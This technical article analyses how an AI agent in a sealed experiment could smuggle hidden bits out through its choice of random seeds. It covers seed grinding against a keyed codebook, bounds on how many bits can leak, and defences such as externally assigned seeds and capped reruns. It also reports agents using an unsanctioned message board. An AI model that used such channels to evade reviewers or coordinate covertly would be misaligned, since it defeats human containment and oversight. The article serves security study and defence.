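# Random seed choice as a covert channel, and externally assigned seeds

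## Random seeds, covert channels and results exported from contained experiments

A random seed is the number that starts a pseudorandom generator, which supplies a program's random choices. In machine learning, the seed slightly affects an experiment's result, and whoever runs the experiment usually chooses it freely. An AI agent running experiments in a sealed environment could use that freedom to hide a message in a released result, by picking a seed that makes the result fit a pattern known to someone outside. Security researchers call this a covert channel, a way of passing information through something not meant to carry it. The obvious remedy is an externally assigned seed, chosen by a process the agent cannot influence. How well this works depends on how much information the channel can carry and whether anyone can verify that a reported result came from the assigned seed.

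### What a seed fixes

Computers can collect true randomness from physical sources such as thermal noise, but these sources deliver numbers too slowly for most applications (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026, *One RNG to Rule Them All*). Programs therefore use a pseudorandom generator, a fixed algorithm that computes a long sequence of random-looking numbers from a seed. Anyone who knows the algorithm and the seed can compute the entire sequence. The raw numbers are integers, typically of 32 or 64 bits. The software converts them by fixed formulas into the distribution the program needs, such as a bell curve, so the seed also determines the converted numbers.

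Training a neural network uses random numbers at many points. Prabhu and colleagues list splitting the data into training and test sets, selecting the small batches used at each step, randomly cropping and flipping training images to add variety, and setting the network's initial weights. They also list dropout, which switches off a random subset of neurons during training so that the network does not rely on a few of them. A language model uses random numbers again when it samples each word of its output.

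Some random choices come after training, in the analysis. A bootstrap interval is an error bar computed by resampling the test results many times, and its endpoints shift a little with the seed. Jitter is a small random displacement that separates overlapping points in a scatter plot, and a new seed moves every point. These later choices deserve attention because they are much faster to repeat than training. Redrawing the jitter takes a fraction of a second, while another training run may take hours.

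All of this makes the outcome of an experiment a function of two inputs:

result = f(configuration, seed)

The configuration is everything that defines the run except its seed: code, data, settings and the rule for when to stop. It has to include the exact software, because the same seed can produce different sequences in different libraries. Prabhu and colleagues found that machine-learning frameworks differ in their random number generators and in how they set seeds, sometimes even between hardware backends of one framework. The equation is also an idealisation, because two runs with the same seed and configuration can differ slightly on graphics processors (GPUs). This GPU nondeterminism comes from how the hardware and software do arithmetic.

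Once the configuration is fixed, the seed is the only thing left to choose, and whoever sets it selects one of the results the configuration can produce. Nobody can tell what accuracy a seed will give without running it, but an agent can rerun the experiment with different seeds and keep the result it prefers. This is possible even with a sound random number generator. Prabhu and colleagues propose software that replaces insecure random functions with sound ones, but they are concerned with a different threat, in which attackers tamper with randomness to degrade a model or weaken its privacy protections.

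### Bits, hash functions and keyed functions

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of M equally likely possibilities conveys log₂ M bits, so a choice among eight is worth 3 bits and a choice among 1,024 is worth 10. When some possibilities are likelier than others, the average information is the entropy,

H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x),

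where the sum runs over all values x that the quantity X can take. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe the term −log₂ P(x) as the surprise of seeing x: zero if x was certain, large if x was rare. An experiment that gave the same number for every seed would have zero entropy, and its seed could carry nothing through that number.

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short output of fixed length. The same input always gives the same output, and in a good hash function, changing one digit of the input gives a very different output. With a cryptographic hash function, nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given output, or two inputs that produce the same output.

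A keyed pseudorandom function adds a secret. It takes a key as well as an input, and without the key its outputs look like coin flips. Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, in *Provably Secure Steganography*, make "look like" exact by means of a game. An adversary submits inputs and gets outputs back, either from the function F under a random key K or from a function g picked at random from all functions of the same shape. The adversary then guesses which of the two it faced by answering 1 or 0. Its advantage is the gap

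|Pr[A answers 1 when facing F with key K] − Pr[A answers 1 when facing g]|.

F is pseudorandom if this gap stays negligible for every adversary with realistic computing time. Two parties who share a key can therefore create a covert channel by using F to assign a meaning to every possible accuracy figure, and an outsider who studies the figures will find no pattern in those meanings.

### From the confinement problem to the subliminal channel

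People have worried about programs leaking data through permitted outputs for more than fifty years. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) imagined a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it does not send the data to the program's owner. Even if the customer blocks files and messages, the program can vary the load it puts on the machine, which another program can observe, or encode data in the bill, which the owner must receive to be paid. Lampson estimated that suitably restricting the form of the bill would reduce the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and thought that eliminating it would take much more far-reaching measures.

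An accuracy figure from a sealed environment poses much the same problem as that bill. The experiment is pointless unless the figure gets out, and a stricter format reduces the leak without eliminating it. Lampson would have called the figure a "legitimate channel", since he kept the term "covert channel" for things like machine load that nobody intended to carry information at all. Later usage is broader. Moskowitz and Kang define a covert channel as any communication channel that exists in a computer system contrary to its design, and the choice of a seed fits that definition.

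Lampson's solution was a principle he called masking, under which the customer, not the confined program, determines what the program feeds into each channel. When the channel is the bill, the customer works out the price in advance from published terms, as in an ordinary purchase order. Assigning an experiment's seed externally applies the same principle. Lampson also named a less demanding option for customers who can tolerate some leakage, which is to put an upper bound on the channel's capacity.

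The closest precedent for the seed channel comes from arms control. In 1978, as Simmons (1998) recounts in *The history of subliminal channels*, the United States was considering a protocol that would let the Soviet Union verify how many Minuteman missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The messages needed digital signatures that the Soviet side could verify and the American side could not forge. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, discovered that these signatures could carry an undetectable covert channel. At first the channel held only a couple of bits per message, but ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000, so five messages could reveal a missile's location. The scheme was never used, though according to the blog post *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), Simmons attributed this to its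 high cost, not to the flaw he had found.

In 1983 Simmons restated the discovery as the prisoners' problem. Two inmates want to plan an escape, and every message between them passes through the warden, who allows the exchange because he can read all of it. The prisoners insist on a way to authenticate messages because they expect the warden to forge some. This arrangement leaves open a hidden route, which Simmons called a subliminal channel.

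Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, explained the trick with its smallest case. Suppose that each permitted message has two encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. The warden decrypts whichever one arrives, finds the text he expected and concludes that the message hides nothing, which Simmons noted is technically right. The receiver also checks which form arrived and so gets one extra bit. With more equally valid forms, the choice can carry up to log₂ of their number in bits. Simmons found a great deal of unused capacity in two signature schemes of the early 1980s. A signed message was three times as long as its text, with one third for the text, one third for authentication and one third wasted. He showed that the wasted third could hold a hidden message as long as the open one. A cryptanalyst broke one of the schemes within a week of his talk, but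 the idea survived because it needs only a choice that the rules of the message leave open.

A seed is a free choice of this kind. An experiment's description gives no reason to prefer seed 7 to seed 8, and both give valid results. Craver, Li and Yu make the same point in *Protocols for data hiding in pseudo-random state* about ordinary media that a program generates partly from random numbers, such as an animated backdrop in a video call. An important difference from signatures is the computing time needed. Simmons's sender could compute directly which form would convey which bit, but an agent that wants a particular accuracy figure generally has to spend computing time trying seeds until one produces it, a practice known as seed grinding.

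### The agent, the reviewer and the receiver

In the contained experiment, the agent is the prisoner who writes. It has no network connection, and information can leave its environment only in an exported artifact, which may be a dataset, number, table or figure. The reviewer, a person or a program, is the warden and decides whether each artifact may leave. The receiver is any person or AI system outside that could decode a message, and it needs only to read the published result.

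The threat rests on three assumptions. First, the agent chooses its own seeds and can run an experiment more than once before reporting. Second, the agent and receiver share a key or convention that the reviewer does not know. They may have arranged it before the agent entered the environment, or, if they are copies of the same model, they might conceivably arrive at it without any contact. Third, the reviewer is competent and honest, and would stop an artifact with stray text or an implausible value.

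If nobody checks an agent's results, the agent could simply make up the last digits and would not need to choose a seed. Seed choice matters when someone reruns the experiment, because the rerun will expose an invented figure but confirm one that came from a chosen seed, since that figure is a real result of the experiment.

There is good evidence that isolated agents sometimes look for unsanctioned ways to communicate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned message board, which can carry far more information than any seed.

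The seed channel can matter even though it is narrow. Engineers traditionally rate a covert channel by its capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably over the long run. Moskowitz and Kang showed how badly this measure can mislead, using a channel that sends its first bit in 1 tick of the clock, its second in 2, its third in 4, and so on, doubling each time. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the channel's capacity is zero, yet it delivers a four-bit message without error in 15 ticks. Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion", under which a system's designers also state how long a message they will tolerate, within what time and at what fidelity.

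This is the better measure for exported results, because an agent may get only a few dozen numbers past the reviewer during a project. Whether that is enough depends on how useful a small part of the secret is. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* separates systems that a small, fixed leak compromises from those that fail only under a high, continuous flow. Stealing model weights requires a high flow, because one gigabyte is eight billion bits, far more than any search over seeds could send. Coordination can take only a few bits. One bit can tell a receiver to act or wait, and three bits can select one of eight plans that both sides already know. Twenty bits can identify one entry among about a million in a public dataset, and that entry can be as long and detailed as the sender likes, since the receiver already has a copy.

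### A ten-minute training run

In a hypothetical experiment, an agent trains an image classifier for 10 minutes, tests it on 10,000 images and exports only the accuracy, to 0.01 percentage point. One image in 10,000 is 0.01 point, so the exported figure reveals the exact number of correct answers. In this example, accuracy varies from seed to seed, roughly following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, or 20 images. The 0.2 is a round number chosen for convenience, and the spread in a real experiment depends on the task, the model and the length of training.

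If the average accuracy over seeds is 94%, about two thirds of all seeds give an accuracy between 93.80% and 94.20%, and about 95% give one between 93.60% and 94.40%. The wider range contains 81 figures to two decimal places. The same configuration can honestly produce any of them, and a reviewer who knows the experiment well would find any of them unremarkable.

Each additional run takes 10 minutes, so one machine can complete six in an hour and 144 in a day. Suppose the reviewer receives a single line that reads 94.07%. The figure is plausible, the run behind it took place, and on an ideal machine a rerun with the same seed would reproduce it exactly. But the reviewer can't tell from that line whether the agent ran the experiment once or 144 times.

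## Two ways a seed can carry a message

Suppose the reviewer receives the line "accuracy 94.07%, seed 2817364051". The agent could have hidden a message in either number. It may have written the message into the seed, in which case the accuracy is whatever that seed produced. Or it may have tried one seed after another until the accuracy itself encoded the message, in which case the receiver doesn't need to see the seed. Both methods hide a message through the choice of seed, but they take different amounts of work and require different countermeasures.

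### The seed as the message

A 32-bit seed can take about 4.3 billion values, and each of them starts a valid run. An agent can write a 32-bit message directly into the seed, enough for four characters of ordinary text, and run the experiment once. A paper that averages its result over five runs may list five seeds, which can carry 160 bits in total. If the agent encrypts the message first, the seed looks like any other random number, as a seed should. The run itself is genuine, so no statistical test on the accuracy will detect the message.

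A reviewer can easily limit the message in a printed seed by requiring seeds from 0 to 9, which leaves the agent log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits per run. The reviewer can also remove the seed from the paper and the logs, but outsiders then cannot reproduce the run exactly.

Withholding the seed does not reliably close this route, either, when the exported artifact is generated text. Mächtle, Sander and colleagues (2026) showed in *Steganography Without Modification* that a receiver can often recover a 32-bit seed from the text alone when a language model used that seed to generate it. Recovery was less reliable for computer code, and it failed at very low temperature, where the model almost always chooses its likeliest word. In both cases the random numbers have little influence on the output, so the output reveals little about the seed.

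An artifact can reveal its seed only if it depends on the seed in enough detail. The accuracy from the ten-minute experiment has only 81 plausible values, so about 50 million seeds on average produce each one, and a receiver cannot work out which of them the agent used. A synthetic dataset with thousands of randomly drawn rows depends on the seed in much more detail, so a reviewer should assume that it may reveal the seed.

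### Seed grinding

When only the accuracy leaves the environment, the accuracy has to carry the message. The agent and the receiver use their keyed function as a codebook, in which 94.07% might stand for 0110 and 94.08% for 1011. The agent runs the experiment, looks up the bits for the result and compares them with the next bits of its message. If they match, it exports the result. Otherwise, it discards the run and tries again with a new seed. The receiver looks up the published figure in the same codebook to get the bits.

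Statisticians call this rejection sampling, which means drawing from a distribution and discarding draws until one meets a condition. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* (2017) traces the idea of hiding messages this way to Ross Anderson. Hopper and colleagues analyzed it rigorously in 2002, and much of the later theoretical work relies on it.

*Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario* (2024) explains that most practical schemes instead hide messages in the output of generative models. These models give an explicit probability for every possible next word, which the sender can use to steer the choice of words directly. A training run provides no such probabilities, so the agent has to rely on trial and error.

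Trial and error helps the sender because it requires almost no knowledge. Hopper and colleagues give the example of a video camera pointed at a complex scene. The sender can take another picture even though nobody could write down the probability of each possible one. Similarly, an agent in a sealed environment doesn't need to know how accuracy varies from seed to seed, as long as it can rerun its experiment.

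### Four bits from a ten-minute run

Suppose the agent in the ten-minute experiment wants to send 4 bits. The codebook gives every accuracy figure one of 16 labels, so each run has a 1 in 16 chance of landing on the right label. The search is like throwing a sixteen-sided die until a particular face comes up. It takes 16 runs on average, or 2 hours and 40 minutes on one machine. The chance of success within N runs is

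1 − (15/16)^N,

which gives the following figures.

| Runs | Time on one machine | Chance of having found a match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 6% |
| 11 | 1 hour 50 minutes | 51% |
| 16 | 2 hours 40 minutes | 64% |
| 36 | 6 hours | 90% |
| 72 | 12 hours | 99% |

The agent will probably finish within a morning, but to be nearly certain of finishing, it has to set aside 12 hours, four and a half times the average. Each additional bit doubles the average time, which limits the channel's capacity.

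The formula is slightly idealised because it treats each run as an independent chance. In fact, the 81 plausible figures share 16 labels, so about five of them carry the label the agent wants, though the exact number depends on the key. For roughly one key in 200, none of them do, and the agent would have to wait for an unusual accuracy or give up.

### What it would mean to detect the message

Hopper and colleagues define security through a game much like the one for keyed functions. A warden, here the reviewer, receives outputs and must decide whether they come from an honest source, which draws each one afresh, or from a sender who hides messages in them.

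The rules favour the reviewer heavily. As Hopper and colleagues set them out in the 2009 journal version, the reviewer knows the hiding method in full. It can sample the honest distribution as often as it likes, which here means running the experiment itself with many seeds. It even chooses the messages that the sender has to hide. All it lacks is the key and the knowledge of which source it faces. At the end it answers 1 for "hidden messages" or 0 for "honest", and its advantage is the gap

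|Pr[W answers 1 when the outputs hide messages] − Pr[W answers 1 when the outputs are honest]|.

The scheme is secure if this gap is negligible for every warden W with realistic computing time. A warden that always answers 1 catches every hidden message but also accuses every honest agent, so its advantage, the difference between the two probabilities, is zero.

### Why the selected result looks honest

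A result can pass this test even after the agent has thrown away fifteen others to get it. The proof begins by replacing the keyed function with an imaginary codebook, in which the label for each possible accuracy figure is chosen by rolling a fair sixteen-sided die. Let P(x) be the probability that an honest run gives accuracy x.

1. Each of the agent's runs gives x with probability P(x), because the agent is running the real experiment with a fresh seed.
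2. The die knows nothing about accuracy. Whatever x is, its label matches the wanted bits with probability 1/16.
3. A run therefore gives x and also matches with probability P(x)/16. Adding this up over all x gives 1/16, the probability that a run matches at all.
4. Among the runs that match, the share with accuracy x is (P(x)/16) ÷ (1/16) = P(x).

The agent rejects fifteen sixteenths of the results, but its selection ignores how good or how common a result is. It therefore rejects ordinary and rare results at the same rate, so their proportions don't change.

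The remaining step replaces the die with the real keyed function F. Suppose a reviewer could tell ground results from honest ones when the agent uses F. Anyone could then test whether an unknown function is F or a random one by running the agent's search with it and showing the reviewer the results. With a random function there is nothing to detect, by steps 1 to 4, so if the reviewer detects something, the function must be F. But F is pseudorandom, which means no feasible test can tell it from a random function, so such a reviewer would need unrealistic computing power. In the version that Hopper and colleagues prove, the reviewer's advantage is at most that of the best attack on the keyed function that uses slightly more computing time than the reviewer.

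This result rules out defences that rely only on studying the exported figures. A reviewer would have to break the cryptography to catch grinding that way, however many honest runs they had for comparison. But some of the result's premises are doubtful for a single accuracy figure.

### Outputs must vary enough

Step 2 is right only the first time a figure appears. If 94.07% has the wrong label, the label will still be wrong when the figure appears in a later run, and the agent is certain to reject it again. This affects common figures most because they repeat most often.

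An extreme case makes the effect visible. Suppose an experiment can give only two results, A in 90% of runs and B in 10%, and the agent wants to send one bit with a fresh random codebook. There are four equally likely codebooks:

- Both results carry the wanted bit, and the agent exports its first run, which is A 90% of the time.
- Neither carries it, and the agent eventually gives up and exports its last run, which is again A 90% of the time.
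- Only A carries it, and the agent exports A.
- Only B carries it, and the agent keeps going until it gets B.

On average, the agent exports A in 70% of cases, while an honest agent would export it in 90%. A reviewer who saw a few dozen such results would notice the difference.

The 2002 proof failed to allow for repeats and concluded that the output of the search had exactly the honest distribution. In *Upper and Lower Bounds on Black-Box Steganography*, Dedić, Itkis and colleagues (2008) report that the analysis was later found to be flawed and that the full version of the paper contains a different construction. The record of that full version, which Hopper and colleagues posted the same year, mentions the correction of "a small error".

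The corrected scheme sends one bit at a time and allows a single retry. If the first draw carries the wrong bit, the sender draws once more and sends the second draw, whichever bit it carries. With a random codebook, the sender keeps the first draw half the time and replaces it half the time, so the probability of sending x is ½P(x) + ½P(x) = P(x), the same as for an honest sender. This hides the message perfectly, but even with highly varied outputs a bit arrives correctly only about three quarters of the time. Dedić and colleagues calculate that the sender needs an error-correcting code that makes the message about five times as long. In the case of A and B, the second draw usually repeats the first, so the bit arrives correctly only 54.5% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

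For a sender that wants several bits at once, Dedić and colleagues propose another repair. When a result repeats, the sender ignores the codebook and throws a fresh die to decide whether to keep it. This restores the honest distribution, but the receiver will misread any result that the sender kept because of the die. The probability of a misreading is at most about

2^(w − h),

where w is the number of bits sent and h is the min-entropy, which measures variety by the likeliest output: h = −log₂ of that output's probability. In the ten-minute experiment the likeliest accuracy has a probability of about 2%, so h is about 5.6. With w = 4 the bound comes to roughly 32%. If the agent skips the repair, the receiver reads every match correctly but the disguise is no longer perfect. The bound on the reviewer's advantage then grows like 2^(2w − h), and in this example it exceeds 1, so it guarantees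 nothing.

Four bits is therefore a lot to encode in one accuracy figure. The agent has to accept either a real chance that the receiver misreads the message or a distortion that makes common figures slightly too rare. That distortion does little to help a reviewer who sees only one result, since any single figure is still plausible. Measuring it would take many results from comparable experiments.

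An agent avoids this problem if it can export more detail. Suppose the artifact gives the accuracy for each of ten classes of image, and the most likely table has a probability of one in a million, so h is about 20. With the repair, the chance of a misreading for the same 4 bits falls to about 1 in 65,000. Without it, the reviewer's advantage is at most about 1 in 2,000 for a single table. This bound leaves aside attacks on the keyed function and searches that end without a match.

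### The message must look random

If the agent used the same codebook every week and always sent 0000, its accuracy figures would keep coming from the same few values, and a reviewer could notice this without the key. *Public-Key Steganography*, by von Ahn and Hopper, gives the exact condition for avoiding such a pattern with a fixed, even public, codebook. If the hidden bits are uniformly random and the codebook divides the honest outputs evenly between 0 and 1, the selected outputs have exactly the honest distribution. If the division is uneven by a small amount ε, the distribution of the selected outputs is off by at most ε for every bit sent.

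Real messages are not random, but encrypted ones look random to anyone without the key. The scheme of Hopper and colleagues instead gives the keyed function a running counter as an extra input, so the codebook changes with every message and 0000 corresponds to different figures each week. This is why their definition can let the warden choose the messages. Both precautions are routine in cryptography, so a reviewer should not count on an agent forgetting them.

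### The key must be secret

A reviewer with the key can do everything the receiver can. It can look up each exported figure and read the message, or at least check whether the bits make sense. The proof gives no protection in that case.

An agent without a prearranged key is in a weaker position. If it relies on a convention that would be obvious to a copy of the same model, a copy working for the reviewer might find it too.

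Von Ahn and Hopper show that the sender and receiver do not need to share a secret, so an agent that carries no secret key can still send a hidden message. The sender encrypts the message with the receiver's public key, using a cipher whose output looks random to everyone except the receiver. It then grinds for those bits with a codebook that anyone may know. A reviewer who looks up every figure in the codebook will find only bits that look random.

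Public-key encryption makes the sender's message longer, typically by a couple of hundred bits or more. At 4 bits per figure, those extra bits alone take at least 50 figures, so an agent with a shared key has a large practical advantage in a project that exports a few dozen figures.

### Draws must be independent, and someone may be counting them

Hopper and colleagues also warn that their proofs hold only if the sender can make perfect, independent draws from the honest distribution. They note that a human may be unable to do this, because someone who writes the same email sixteen times will remember the first fifteen attempts, and a real warden would take advantage of that. A training run is much better suited to making independent draws, because a run with a fresh seed doesn't depend on the runs before it.

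The runs take time, however, and the indistinguishability proof doesn't cover timing unless it counts as part of the output. Hopper and colleagues include a timestamp with every bit in their 2002 model, and note that an enemy might detect a hidden message by analysing the timing. Records of computing time can therefore expose grinding even when the exported figures cannot, for example when an agent takes nearly three hours to report on a ten-minute experiment.

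### Editing results, planting data in weights and grinding nonces

An agent could also run the experiment once, get 94.05% and report 94.07%. This takes 10 minutes instead of 2 hours and 40 minutes, but a rerun would expose the change. Hopper and colleagues observed in 2002 that most proposals for hiding messages worked by altering a single sample in this way. They suspected that many had failed because their designers ignored what honest outputs look like. An agent that knows the distribution of honest results can avoid that mistake and invent figures that pass every statistical test.

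Planting data in a model's weights is editing on a much larger scale. An agent can store one bit in the final digit of each weight, without any search and with little effect on accuracy, so a network with a million weights can hold 125,000 bytes. The method works only if the weights leave the environment, so a rule against exporting weights stops it, though not a message hidden in an accuracy figure. An agent could also retrain a network until a keyed function of the finished weights gave the right bits. That would be seed grinding, so the weights would be genuine but the message would be only a few bits long.

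Cryptographers know the same search from digital signatures, where a signer can try one nonce (a random number used once) after another until the signature encodes the chosen bits. Mächtle and colleagues compare the randomness in a language model's output to a signature's nonce. Each attempt at a signature takes a tiny fraction of a second, while each attempt at the accuracy figure takes 10 minutes. Seed hacking, or trying many seeds and keeping the best-looking result, takes as long per attempt as grinding, but it pushes the reported accuracy upwards, whereas a grinding agent can accept an ordinary figure.

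## How many bits a search over seeds can carry

In the ten-minute experiment, an agent needs 16 runs on average to put a 4-bit message into one accuracy figure, and each further bit doubles that number. The agent can't do better, even with a codebook designed around the experiment, because the number of results it can look at before exporting one limits the length of the message, whatever code it shares with the receiver.

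### One result chosen from N

Let N be the number of attempts, and let P(x) again be the probability that an honest run gives the result x. The agent looks at N independent results and exports one of them. It can export x only if x came up at least once. Each run gives x with probability P(x), and the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. Therefore

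Pr[the agent exports x] ≤ N·P(x).

By selecting, the agent can make a result at most N times likelier than it is in honest work.

Now suppose the message is one of 2^k equally likely k-bit strings. Any codebook the agent and receiver use divides the possible results into 2^k groups, one for each message.

1. For a given message, the chance that the exported result falls in the right group is at most N times the honest probability of that group. This follows from adding up the inequality above over all results in the group.
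2. Each result belongs to one group, so the honest probabilities of all the groups add up to 1.
3. Averaging step 1 over the 2^k messages gives N × 1/2^k.

The receiver's chance of success therefore satisfies

Pr[the receiver recovers the message] ≤ N/2^k.

These steps don't depend on how the two sides arrived at their codebook, so the bound covers secret keys as well as conventions that copies of a model might share. For reliable delivery, 2^k can't be much larger than N, so one artifact carries about log₂ N bits. The 144 runs that fit into a day give 7.2 bits. If the agent tried to send 32 bits in the same day, its chance of success would be at most 1 in 30 million.

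The bound is slightly loose because it counts a case in which two runs both match as two successes. Plain trial and error achieves the best possible chance of success when the codebook divides the honest results evenly. For 4 bits and 16 runs, that chance is the 64% calculated earlier, while the simpler bound gives 100%. An uneven codebook does worse because messages with large groups of results gain less than messages with small groups lose.

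Developers of language models perform the same kind of selection for a different purpose. In best-of-n sampling, they generate n answers and keep the one that a scoring function ranks highest. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) studied how far this moves the output from the model's usual distribution, P, to the distribution after selection, Q. They measured the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(Q(x)/P(x)) over answers x drawn from Q. Earlier papers had given this as exactly log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula is only an upper limit.

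A codebook is also a ranking, with the matching results at the top, so the same limit applies to grinding. It also limits how much the receiver learns about the message on average. The limit in bits is log₂ N − 1.44(N − 1)/N, which is zero for a single run and about 2.6 for 16 runs. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the calculation to the Rényi divergences, a family of measures with an adjustable parameter. As the parameter grows, the limit approaches log N, which restates this section's first inequality.

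### What lowering N achieves

Every defence against grinding can be read as a cap on N. If the rules allow only seeds from 0 to 9, N is at most 10 for each configuration. A computing budget limits N to the number of runs that fit within it. An externally assigned seed with a single permitted run makes N equal to 1, and the bound is then 1/2^k, which the receiver could achieve by guessing.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a way to catch stolen model weights hidden in a language model's answers. Its guarantees depend on two assumptions: the attacker can't choose the seed or restart until a wanted draw appears, and the number of retries is limited and can be audited. Otherwise, an attacker could send data through the choice of random samples while every answer still looked normal.

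Moderate limits on the number of runs achieve little, because the message length depends on the logarithm of that number. A limit of 1,000 runs allows about 10 bits, and a limit of 100 still allows 6.6. Even allowing a second run raises the receiver's chance of getting a yes-or-no message right from 50% to 75%.

A few bits may also be enough to do damage. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that limiting leaked information need not limit harm when both sender and receiver can reason strategically. An ordinary program that leaks customer data won't necessarily leak the most damaging part first. But two agents with enough common knowledge might each work out which yes-or-no question about the data matters most, so that only the answer has to pass through the channel.

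Schroeder de Witt argues that a capacity limit protects against harm only if the sender isn't strategic, the two sides can't agree on a damaging question, or the limit is lower than the entropy of the answer. The argument is conceptual and isn't tested with experiments. It implies that ordinary limits still protect against harm that is spread over many bits, as with model weights, but that only N = 1 is low enough for a secret that comes down to one bit.

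### Senders that can only sample

The N/2^k bound assumes that the agent exports a result it really obtained. Dedić and colleagues proved a similar limit for senders that can export anything. They studied black-box schemes, in which the sender can request honest outputs and knows a lower bound on how varied they are, but uses no other knowledge about them. They counted samples separately from ordinary computation because a sample may take far more resources, as it does when each one is a training run.

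Their theorem states that a secure and reliable black-box scheme sending w bits per document needs at least c·2^w samples per document. More exactly, the expected number is at least

(2^w/e) × (½ − ρ − εR).

Here e is about 2.718, ρ is the chance that the receiver misreads the message, and ε is the advantage of a reviewer who can test whether an output is one the honest source could produce. R is a constant close to 1 if honest outputs make up a small part of all conceivable ones. As ρ and ε approach zero, c tends to 1/(2e), or about 0.18. The theorem covers both public-key and shared-secret schemes.

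The proof first covers a sender that sends only outputs it has sampled. If it sends l documents and takes N samples in total, it can choose the documents in at most "N choose l" ways, so it can convey at most that many of the 2^(lw) possible messages. For a single document, this is at most a fraction N/2^w of the possible messages, which matches the bound above.

The second part of the proof covers senders that invent outputs. Dedić and colleagues construct honest sources that use only a random subset of the conceivable outputs. A sender that invents an output will probably pick one outside the subset, and a reviewer who can test whether an output is in the subset will catch it. In the contained experiment, rerunning with the reported seed is a comparable test.

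Dedić and colleagues' schemes take 2^w samples on average to hide w bits per document, which is within a factor of 2e of the proven minimum. A better black-box scheme could therefore carry less than 2.5 extra bits per document with the same number of samples, and they suspect that part of this gap comes from slack in the proof. The gap matters for short messages. For 4 bits, the theorem proves only that about 3 runs are needed, while their schemes take 16 on average.

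The theorem also concerns schemes meant to work on any sufficiently varied source. Every such scheme needs this many samples on some source, but a particular experiment might need fewer. The N/2^k bound holds for any particular experiment, provided that the agent exports a real result and can't predict what a seed will give.

The theorem also differs from the seed channel in that its sender receives fresh random draws, whereas an agent picks the seed itself. *Algorithm Substitution Attacks from a Steganographic Perspective* covers a closer case, in which an attacker chooses the random input to an encryption program and sees the output, but knows nothing about the program's inner workings. The number of hidden bits per output can grow only with the logarithm of the security parameter, which sets the length of the keys. This agrees with the log₂ N rule, because the number of attempts an attacker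 can feasibly make grows as a fixed power of that parameter. The same paper proves that a deterministic algorithm, which always gives the same output for the same input, can't carry a hidden message without detection.

### Predicting results without running them

These limits do not hold if the sender can predict a seed's result without running the experiment. Dedić and colleagues note that schemes that use such knowledge can be much more efficient than black-box ones.

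Suppose the agent exports the list of images in its test set along with the accuracy. The seed determines this list through a shuffle before training. The agent can compute the shuffle for millions of seeds, choose one whose list encodes the message, and then train once. The log contains only one training run, even though N was in the millions. N therefore has to count every result the agent can compute or predict, including those from runs it never started.

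With some generators, the agent doesn't even need to search. If the artifact reveals numbers that come almost directly from the generator, and the generator's formula can be inverted, the agent can solve for a seed that gives the numbers it wants.

Training accuracy is much harder to predict. An agent might make a rough forecast from the first minute of a run, but this is of little use with a keyed codebook, because neighbouring figures have unrelated labels. An agent that expects roughly 94.1% still doesn't know which bits it will get. The agent and receiver could agree on a coarser code, such as "above average" and "below average", for which a rough forecast is good enough, but it would carry only one bit per figure.

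### The entropy of the output

However many runs the agent makes, one accuracy figure can hold only so much. For a quantity that follows a bell curve and takes whole-number values, the entropy is approximately

H ≈ log₂(σ√(2πe)),

where σ is the standard deviation. In the example σ is 20 images, which gives log₂ 82.7, or about 6.4 bits.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proves that no scheme can always deliver a message correctly if the message's entropy exceeds the output's entropy rounded up to a whole bit. If an accuracy figure could always deliver a random 10-bit message, anyone could compress such messages by storing the figure instead, which takes about 7 bits on average. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that such compression is impossible.

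The limit of 6.4 bits applies to an agent whose figures follow the honest distribution. An agent willing to produce an unusual pattern could report rare figures more often, but the reviewer still has to accept each one. If the reviewer accepts A different figures, each figure can carry at most log₂ A bits. A reviewer who accepts everything within three standard deviations, from 93.40% to 94.60%, accepts 121 figures, which raises the limit to 6.9 bits, a gain of only about half a bit.

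The agent's message can therefore carry no more bits than the smaller of log₂ N and the entropy of the output. In the example, these limits are equal at about 83 runs, or 14 hours of computing, and further runs can't lengthen the message. Beirami and colleagues give a simple case where the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The formula log n − (n − 1)/n grows without limit as n increases, but the true divergence never exceeds log 2, which is one bit.

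A reviewer can lower the entropy by rounding the accuracy figure. The figure carries about 3 bits when reported to one decimal place, but only about 0.1 bits when rounded to a whole percentage, because it is then 94% in nearly 99% of runs. The reduction is this large only because the average lies in the middle of a rounding interval. If the average were 93.5%, the figure would round to 93% or 94% about equally often and would carry a full bit. Rounding also discards information that readers may want, although the second decimal of a single run is weak evidence about the method when accuracy varies by 0.2 points from seed to seed.

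Entropy only weakly limits how many bits a detailed table can carry. A theorem of Hopper and colleagues, restated in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, shows that a sender with unlimited time can hide nearly as many bits as the output's min-entropy. A table with thousands of random entries could hold thousands of bits if its seed were long enough. The agent would then be limited by the time it takes to find a table that encodes its message.

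### Splitting the message

Suppose the agent wants to send 32 bits in a table that depends on one seed. Every new seed changes the whole table, so the agent has to match all 32 bits at once. This takes 2³² runs on average, or about 4.3 billion. Run one after another at 10 minutes each, they would take about 80,000 years.

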